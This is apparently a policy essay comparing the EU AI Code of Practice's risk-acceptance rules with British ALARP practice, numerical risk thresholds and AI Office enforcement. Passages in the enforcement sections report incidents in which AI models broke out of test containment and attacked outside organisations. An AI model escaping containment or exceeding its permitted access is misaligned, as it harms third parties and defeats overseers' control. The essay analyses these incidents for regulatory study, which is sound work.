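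The legislators instead chose the Parliament's phrase about technical feasibility. They left out the Parliament's proposal that a provider should "reasonably" judge the risk acceptable. That proposal would have made it easier to argue about cost.

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, still reads the final text as an ALARP test, including gross disproportion. This reading would make Article 9 more workable, but Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, and the paper Teichmann cites for that test is about investment risk. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, which fits poorly with the idea that it already contains a balancing test.

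The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Article 9 duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Rather oddly, the developer of a recruitment tool will have an explicit duty to reduce risks that are already acceptable, while the provider of the far more powerful model behind it has no such duty under the Code. One possible justification is that the tool has a single purpose, so its developer can see which improvements are feasible and what its users would lose. A restriction on a general-purpose model can interfere with thousands of unrelated uses.

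### The second filter

After fitting its first filter, the hypothetical provider estimates that its model will still cause an average of €10 million of harm a year through cyberattacks. A second filter would halve this harm, preventing €5 million a year. The table shows what each test would require if the second filter cost €2 million or €20 million a year.

| Test | Spending limit per year | Filter costing €2 million | Filter costing €20 million |
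|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | None set, as the risk is acceptable | Optional | Optional |
| Ordinary cost-benefit test | €5 million | Required | Not required |
| ALARP with a factor of 3 | €15 million | Required | Not required |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | €50 million | Required | Required |

At the lower price, the Code lets the provider save €2 million a year by omitting a filter that would prevent €5 million of harm to other people. No version of ALARP would allow this. At the higher price, the filter costs four times as much as the harm it would prevent, so whether ALARP requires it depends on the disproportion factor. HSE suggests a larger factor for higher risks, so the provider and its regulator would probably argue about whether the risk was high.

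Further reduction may not always be optional. If most other providers already used two filters, the AI Office could object that one was not "appropriate". A provider could also write its own version of ALARP into its Framework, for instance by calling a risk acceptable only when no reasonably practicable safeguard remains to be added. The Code allows this but does not require it.

A filter can also have drawbacks that don't appear in the provider's accounts. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electric surgical tool that becomes safer at lower power but no longer works properly. The second filter might similarly block security researchers who use the model to find and fix weaknesses. If their work would have prevented €3.5 million of harm a year, the filter's net benefit falls to €1.5 million. It would then fail an ordinary cost-benefit test even at a cost of €2 million, but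 ALARP with a factor of 3 would still require it.

The €10 million estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. It could represent a steady series of small frauds, or a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a €10 billion attack that shuts down hospitals across Europe. British safety law would treat the two differently. The 1974 Act protects health and safety, so an assessment under it would count patients who died because their hospital lost its computers, but not money stolen from a bank.

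Some harms have no accepted monetary value. Teichmann notes that the AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for losses of privacy or autonomy, and the same difficulty would arise with a model that manipulated voters. A company can put a figure on such a harm, but the figure mostly reflects a judgement about how much the harm matters.

Even for financial losses, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true harm were €1 million a year, the €2 million filter would cost four times its benefit, so a disproportion factor of 3 would no longer require it. If the true harm were €100 million a year, the €20 million filter would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE has warned of errors this large for offshore accidents, with which engineers have much more experience.

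### Would ALARP suit advanced AI?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how many industries combine an upper limit on risk with an ALARP zone below it, and notes that this may keep companies working to reduce risk. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the Code, which has no ALARP zone.

British engineers who work on autonomous machines already know ALARP. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) follows UK defence policy in defining "acceptably safe", and explains that this typically includes showing that the risk is both tolerable and ALARP. The Code's drafters could have defined "acceptable" the same way.

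*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) extends the test to neural networks and other complex models that engineers use in safety-critical work. It proposes estimating the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs and comparing it with the benefits of using the model. This is practical if the model is used for one task, such as predicting when a bridge will need repair. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, so the provider would struggle to estimate either the harm or the benefits.

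*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite and would overwhelm any ordinary risk calculation. It proposes ALARP as a way to ease this problem. But if the harm really is infinite, any reduction in its probability is also worth an infinite amount, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate and the provider could never justify releasing the model. ALARP helps here only if the provider and regulator stop multiplying probability by severity and ask which practical safeguards are missing.

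ALARP would also partly address a weakness in how AI companies compare themselves with one another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists ALARP among established techniques, but finds that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds and increasingly rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The Code's shorter route for "similarly safe or safer" models is much the same.

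If each AI company compares its model with its competitors' latest models, the baseline shifts with each release, and total risk can rise without any single comparison looking bad. Under ALARP, a company would also have to consider what more it could do to reduce its own risk, whatever its competitors were doing. This would not cap total risk, since ten companies could each reduce their own risk as far as was reasonable and together still create too much.

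Good practice is a more serious obstacle. British inspectors rely on standards that HSE has recognised, but the Code's glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as best, so the industry largely sets its own benchmark. Fraser and Bello y Villarino illustrate this danger with Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. If enough companies did the same, accepted practice would weaken, and so would any ALARP test that relied on it.

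The commercial value of AI models could weaken the test too. If a model would earn €100 million a week, delaying its release by four weeks for more testing would lose €400 million in revenue. If that counts as a cost, ALARP with a factor of 10 would require the delay only if the provider expected it to prevent at least €40 million of harm. The more profitable the model, the easier it would be to justify releasing it early. A limit on acceptable risk does not depend on revenue, which is a good reason to keep one alongside any duty to reduce risk.

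ALARP is most useful for AI where the improvement is obvious and easy to make. Nobody needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to see that Anthropic should have properly isolated its hacking tests from the internet. HSE asked chemical plants what more they could do and why they had not done it, and those two questions would work for many such cases without any figures. A provider could answer them by listing the safeguards it had considered and rejected, with a reason for each. The Code requires a Model Report to describe the safeguards that the provider adopted and their limitations, but not those it rejected.

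## Could numerical limits on tolerable risk be set for frontier AI?

HSE's best-known limits cap one person's annual chance of death, so they would do little to restrain frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) if it could kill millions of people at once. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed everyone in Britain, each resident's annual risk would also be 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of HSE's upper limit for the public.

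Regulators therefore set separate limits on societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who studied which dangers the public accepts. It argues that arms-race logic has replaced such limits in AI.

### Accidents that kill many people

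HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live near large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to them, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements.

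Engineers can compare a site's risk with such a limit by drawing an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents might kill N or more people for each value of N.

ONR is stricter with nuclear sites. Its 2026 draft sets a Basic Safety Level of 1 in 100,000 a year and a Regulatory Focus Level of 1 in 10 million a year for the total risk of accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people. The count includes people who would die of cancer years later.

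Limits elsewhere vary widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey of limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. For transporting dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission considered 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in 1 million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office set the corresponding limits at 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

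Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from another industry or country. Shipping regulators attempted a cost-benefit analysis. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would suit AI poorly, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model helped make it.

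### A limit for a million deaths

Neither HSE nor ONR gives a figure for a million deaths. The simplest way to get one is to assume that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths then becomes 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths, which is 20,000 times as many. The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting figure and the rule for extending it.

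| Starting figure | How the permitted frequency falls | Limit for a million or more deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit | In proportion to deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| HSE limit | With the square of deaths | 1 in 2 trillion |
| ONR Safety Level | In proportion to deaths | 1 in 1 billion |
| ONR Focus Level | In proportion to deaths | 1 in 100 billion |

The square rule would suit someone who thinks that one disaster with 1,000 deaths is much worse than ten disasters with 100 deaths each, a view that no calculation can prove right or wrong.

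These numbers are only illustrative, because HSE set its limit for single industrial sites. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium, and a global AI disaster would be much less like an accident at a chemical works than either of those. Many AI disasters would also involve a deliberate attacker, whereas the Canvey figure concerns accidents.

The result also depends on what the limit covers. If 100 British sites each ran exactly at HSE's limit, the country would average one accident killing at least 50 people every 50 years. If ten companies each offered five advanced models, a limit of 1 in 100 million a year for each model would allow a total risk of 1 in 2 million a year. The same limit for each company would allow a total of 1 in 10 million. If the limit covered the whole industry, each model's share would be 1 in 5 billion.

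American rocket-launch regulators faced a similar problem. They used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. When they replaced these with one limit for all three, they set it at 1 in 10,000, which kept the total about the same. If limits aren't adjusted for the number of risks they cover, an AI provider could split cyberattacks into ten scenarios, apply the full limit to each and accept ten times the risk.

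The time period a limit covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release could miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung set out the case for numerical limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in 2024. They distinguished capability thresholds, which most companies use, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold can express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can see whether it is stricter about one than the other. But they considered risk estimates too unreliable to determine release decisions. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

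*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which would allow about one such attack a decade. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree whether a model had crossed them. The 10% limit would probably not meet this standard without a definition of "damage" and an agreed way to estimate its probability.

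Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make a much more detailed attempt in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that attackers would cause without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their benchmark for too much additional harm is $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk.

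Anterola and colleagues calculate that a company with a model like Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. Even if the baseline cost of cybercrime were only $100 billion, public access would add about $13 billion, so it would exceed the benchmark regardless of the exact baseline. But this conclusion depends on numbers of attacks and success rates that they chose themselves. They also acknowledge comparing a yearly total with a legal figure meant for a single incident.

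The lowest capability threshold does not rely on this calculation. A model would reach it by completing AISI's whole 32-step network attack within 100 million tokens. The lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate must also be above zero. This requirement is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the chosen method, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, so one lucky run would still be enough.

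They found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold for biological weapons. For AI that speeds up AI research, they based the threshold on the observed rate of progress instead of expected harm.

A numerical cap could also be far looser than anything HSE would tolerate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the scenario, the cap reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are illustrative judgements.

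### How researchers estimate the risk

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI faulted companies for lacking a quantitative risk tolerance. It has also tried to produce estimates that could be compared with such a tolerance. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a danger into scenarios and each scenario into steps. They estimate the harm without AI, then ask experts how each step would change if a model could complete particular benchmark tasks. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their disagreements and revise their answers. A computer then samples repeatedly from the ranges to estimate the total harm.

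*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the researchers approached 43 experts, and nine made estimates. For the rest, the researchers used a language model playing the part of various experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

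The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced them in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts, who often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline they had received. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the humans expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. One human apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure only a third as high.

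Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their estimates also become outdated quickly because they depend on how well models perform on two hacking benchmarks. By July 2026, models could solve about 93% of the tasks in one of them, Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues excluded it.

### Can anyone test a model against a limit?

No one can confirm from experience that the annual probability of a catastrophe is as low as 1 in 100 million. Three years without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual probability is below about 63%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100 million with the same confidence would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe.

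The chance of an error in the analysis can also matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a provider calculates a risk of 1 in 100 million, equal to the limit, but there is a 1% chance that it has overlooked something that makes the true risk 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the limit.

Asking more experts helps only up to a point. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, assuming governments and companies took no additional measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, the estimate was 21.5%.

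A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or two million times the limit extrapolated from HSE's figure. The two are not directly comparable, since a $100 billion loss need not kill anybody. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85% likely. The risks overlap, so the total implied by the panel's answers is lower, but the separate estimates don't show how much lower. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

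Rough estimates can still be useful if they are far above a limit. A provider whose own experts put the risk at 2% a year could not reasonably claim to meet a limit of 1 in 100 million, even if that estimate might be 1,000 times too high. Proving that a model's risk is below such a limit is much harder. A very strict limit could therefore be used to identify some unacceptable models, but a provider would still lack good evidence that any other model was safe enough.

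Defenders of risk modelling point out that nuclear engineers also started with little data. In 1975, American regulators published the Reactor Safety Study, which combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American commercial reactors had then run for a combined total of only a few hundred years. A 1978 review found that the study had understated its uncertainty. In 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, which suggests that the estimated frequency was too low, though one accident is weak evidence.

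Even so, the method revealed which failures contributed most to the risk, and engineers kept improving it. American regulators also avoided relying on it too heavily. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they use their numerical safety goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new protections. This is a good precedent for AI, but nuclear engineers had failure records for individual parts, and those parts, unlike hackers, do not look for ways around safeguards.

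### Using a limit to choose a tier

A limit can help a provider decide where a tier should begin even if nobody can measure the risk precisely. The hypothetical provider from earlier sections set its cyber tier to begin at a score of 50% on a hacking test. Suppose it will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that causes €10 billion of damage. It expects 20 groups to attempt such an attack with its model each year and its filter to stop 19 of them. Its experts estimate each attempt's chance of success at different test scores.

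| Test score | Success of one attempt | Yearly risk without the filter | Yearly risk with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 800 |

On these figures, the provider needs the filter once its model scores above 50%, and a stronger safeguard before the score reaches 70%. The Code lets a provider describe a risk in words, but a calculation like this would give the AI Office specific assumptions to challenge, such as the number of groups or the strength of the filter.

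The provider would have a reason to make those assumptions optimistic. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to aim for a convenient total. Regulators could also check the estimates.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that researchers disagree about whether risks to fundamental rights can be expressed numerically.

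The same paper describes robust decision making, a climate-planning technique in which planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate. Its value for frontier AI is largely untested, but it would be easy to apply here. If the provider's experts could be too optimistic by a factor of five, the risk without the filter would reach the limit at a score of 40%. A cautious provider would start the tier there, which would put its model, at 38%, 2 points below the tier instead of 12.

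## Who decides what level of AI risk is acceptable?

Whether the hypothetical provider starts its cyber tier at 40% or 50% depends partly on evidence about hackers and filters, and partly on how much risk someone is willing to let others bear, which no test can determine. Four powers shape that decision: writing the acceptance criterion, applying it to a particular model or plant, reviewing the result, and overruling it.

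| Power | EU Code | UK nuclear sites | UK offshore installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criterion | The provider, in its Framework | Parliament set the ALARP duty; HSE and ONR set the risk levels | Parliament set the ALARP duty; HSE and the industry set the figures |
| Applying it | The provider, in its Model Report | The operator, in its safety case | The operator, in its safety case |
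| Reviewing the result | The AI Office, whose approval the provider does not need | ONR, which examines a sample of the safety case | HSE and the Secretary of State, before the platform operates |
| Overruling it | The Commission, which can restrict or recall the model | ONR, which can refuse a licence or shut the plant | HSE and the Secretary of State, who can reject or suspend the safety case |

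Companies assess their own risks under both the Code and the British system, but under the Code an AI provider also writes the test for acceptable risk. British ministers and regulators disagree about which of them should define tolerable risk for nuclear sites, but both assume that a public body will define it.

### When the AI Office sees the evidence

The deadlines for approving and sharing a Framework may leave the AI Office only about a week to read a new provider's risk acceptance criterion before the provider's first model goes on the market.

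The AI Office can receive the evidence in the Model Report even later. If the hypothetical provider releases its model on Monday 1 March 2027 and uses the full extension of 15 business days, the AI Office would get an interim report with the provider's reasons for accepting the risk at about the time of release. It might not see the full test results until 22 March, three weeks after customers got the model.

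If the AI Office found the interim justification absurd, it could still demand more information the same day, but the model would stay on the market while the provider replied.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the four articles of the AI Act that contain the Commission's main powers.

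| Article | Power | Reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to providers since 24 August, and to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

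The postponement of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not delay these powers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk at EU level. The Commission therefore probably needs evidence about the particular model. Officials would struggle to justify an order solely because they thought a cyber tier should begin at 40% instead of 50%. If a provider challenged a fine in court, the Commission would normally have to prove the infringement, whereas a British employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

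The maximum fine is large in absolute terms but equals only about 11 days of a company's revenue. If a new model would bring in a fifth of a provider's revenue, delaying it by 55 days would cost as much as the maximum fine. If the provider expected only an even chance of being fined, a four-week delay would cost more than the expected fine. This ignores damage to the provider's reputation, but it suggests that a fine alone may not deter a provider from releasing a model early.

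A recall would be much more expensive, because the provider would lose its EU sales of the model for as long as the order lasted. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls recall the sharpest tool in the Act. On 11 September, when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

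The Commission also needs enough staff to find the problems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people in July. That is less than a fifth of the number of Anthropic employees who see each unredacted Risk Report. The AI Office does not have to repeat a provider's work, and it can bring in outside experts. But a small team will find it hard to examine several Model Reports closely if providers release new models within weeks of one another.

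### How it has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The AI Office asked all the providers about their general obligations and also asked those with systemic-risk models about Article 55. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web puts the number of providers at more than 30 in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

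Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October, she listed security, outside evaluation and providers' monitoring of how their models are used among the issues. All three matter when judging whether a risk is acceptable, but nobody has reported that the Commission asked a provider to defend the level of risk the provider accepts.

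The AI Office made more pointed requests in October, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had attacked outside organisations during hacking tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office then asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

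By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected the investigations to open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

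The companies may argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The result may depend on when each test took place and which models were on the EU market by then. Cornelißen notes that the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

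The Code covers development before release, and both companies have signed it, but it is voluntary, and any fine would have to be based on the Act. If the exemption does apply, the provider holds all four powers during testing, at least under the AI Act. Virkkunen, the technology chief, is more confident about the law. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports her view that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

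The Commission may have plenty of time to decide. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give it five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. However, the title of the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* refers to proceedings about AI systems, so cases about models may follow different rules.

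The AI Office also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to 高, but Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. The Code gives a signatory five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company becomes aware of it.

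New reporting channels may help. Members of the public and companies that build products on another company's model can now complain to the AI Office. A separate channel lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations confidentially. That channel could matter most for acceptance decisions, because an employee may know that colleagues disputed a risk estimate that looks uncontroversial in the Model Report.

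### What counts as best practice?

Each provider sets its own criterion, but other parts of the Code limit what it can defend as "appropriate". A provider can show that a tier or safety margin is appropriate by following best practice, although providers themselves largely determine what best practice is.

Suppose six companies make such models, and all of them start their cyber tier at 60%. A seventh company could copy the figure and argue that it had followed best practice, even if most independent researchers thought 60% was far too high. In Britain, the figure would not count as good practice until HSE recognised it, whereas the Code's definition of best practice requires no such recognition from a regulator.

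The AI Office would have two good replies to the seventh company. First, the definition of best practice covers processes, measures and methods, and it is doubtful whether a decision to tolerate a certain amount of risk is any of these. Best practice might therefore cover how to run the hacking test but not where to set the tier. Second, the AI Office could object that a tier at 60% is unsuitable however many companies use it.

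The Framework, the tests and the methods of estimating risk must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Following the other providers is therefore not enough for these tasks. University researchers and government institutes can advance the state of the art without the providers' agreement. But researchers have much better methods for testing a model than for choosing how much risk to accept, so there is no agreed figure for a cyber tier.

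Signatories must also keep a record of why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and the AI Office can ask to see that record. This makes it risky for a company to copy a competitor's tier without reasoning of its own.

### Standards, scientists and outside evaluators

According to the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same issues. A harmonised European standard would eventually matter more, because the Code is only a stopgap until one exists. But that standard might still leave companies to decide what risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level. A similar AI standard would make companies' procedures more alike but let each company choose its own limit.

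The AI Office could have a more direct influence. Signatories recognise in the recitals that the Code must be read in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could therefore narrow their discretion without redrafting the Code, for example by publishing examples of cyber tiers that it considers too high. It does not appear to have published any guidance on how much systemic risk is acceptable.

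The Scientific Panel could supply some of the expertise for such guidance. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members in June. According to the Commission, they serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, most work in universities, and no more than three are nationals of the same country. The panel therefore gives the AI Office advice from people who mostly do not work for the companies it supervises.

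The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and it contributed questions to the October requests. Signatories must also take account of relevant information from the panel when they list the risks their models might pose. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed work on evaluations and on the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention any work on how much of each risk to accept.

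Outside evaluators have no say over the criterion, but they can make it harder for a provider to apply it leniently. If the hypothetical provider measured its model at 38% and an outside evaluator measured it at 52%, the provider would have to explain the difference. The provider includes any available report by the evaluator in its Model Report. Other researchers can test the model after release, and the provider cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

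It matters who these evaluators are because the provider chooses them and would normally pay them. The Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. In July 2026 the AI Office proposed to 19 organisations a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records broadly positive feedback, some concerns, and participants' suggestions on how to score financial independence. The AI Office describes its position as provisional. If it adopts the system, a provider will find it harder to choose an evaluator that depends on it for business.

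### Will companies' limits become stricter?

Critics can fairly say that AI companies currently set their own limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office can intervene, but it has not publicly rejected any company's criterion in the four months since it gained its powers.

Defenders of the Code expect this to change as the AI Office compares companies. It receives every signatory's unredacted Framework, which rival companies cannot see. If three providers start their cyber tiers at 40%, 50% and 60%, it can ask the third why its tier should start higher for a similar model. The provider at 40% would have to record its reasons if it wanted to move to 60%. Repeated questions could push the laxest companies towards the stricter ones even if the AI Office never published a number.

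British experience suggests that a vague legal standard can become clearer through use. "Reasonably practicable" was no more precise in 1949 than "acceptable" is now, but regulators and courts gave it meaning through guidance, inspections and prosecutions. However, HSE first published its tolerability limits in 1988, 14 years after the Health and Safety at Work Act. AI developers release new models every few months, so the AI Office would have to move much faster.

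Enforcement could also encourage lax rules, because proving that a company broke its own rule is much easier than proving that the rule was too lax. Suppose two providers have models that score 45%, and neither has fitted a filter. One promised to fit a filter at 40% and has plainly broken its promise. The other set its tier at 60% and has kept to its Framework, although its model is just as dangerous. If the AI Office pursued only the first company, other providers would learn to set high tiers and describe them vaguely.

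To avoid this, the AI Office has to examine a company's risk criterion as well as the company's compliance with it. A decision against OpenAI or Anthropic might be its first chance to explain publicly why a risk was too high. But an investigation of the summer's incidents could instead find only that test computers were poorly isolated. The companies might then improve their security without anyone considering how much risk they should be allowed to accept.

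When the regulator says little, there is little public pressure on companies to make up for it. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since describing a filter in detail would help people get around it. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has become stricter. By contrast, HSE and ONR publish their risk levels, so anyone can argue that these are too high or too low.

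The evidence so far supports the critics' description of the present arrangement. The Code gives the AI Office the means to raise companies' standards over time, but the requests it has sent do not yet show that it is trying to do so.

### A government power to block training

Political leaders and some companies want governments to intervene earlier. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for "pacing" frontier models in September, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before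 using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The power to block training would fill a gap in the European rules. Before a model goes on the market, the research exemption may leave the Commission unable to overrule a company that considers its model's risks acceptable. A government with the power Amodei describes could stop training before a dangerous model existed, which matters if the model could escape or be stolen before release.

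David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. Strict rules can benefit leading companies by keeping out new competitors. If compliance cost each company €50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns €50 billion and 10% for one that earns €500 million. Anthropic also has more experience of risk assessments than most newcomers, and a law modelled on its methods would suit it.

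However, the power to block training would most affect the companies that train the most advanced models, including Anthropic. A legislator could also reduce the burden on smaller companies, as the Code does by letting them put less detail in their Model Reports. The industry would still have influence if nothing changed, because a company that writes its own acceptance criterion, and can defend it by citing its competitors' practices, already has more control over the standard than most companies could get by lobbying a regulator.

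Sacks's objection is strongest if the government would depend on the leading companies to define "risky". An official who can stop a training run still needs a rule for when to do so. If that rule came from the company's own framework, the government would be enforcing a limit the company had chosen. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait avoids part of this problem, because an inspector can count the days without estimating the risk. Somebody would still have to decide which models count as "much stronger".
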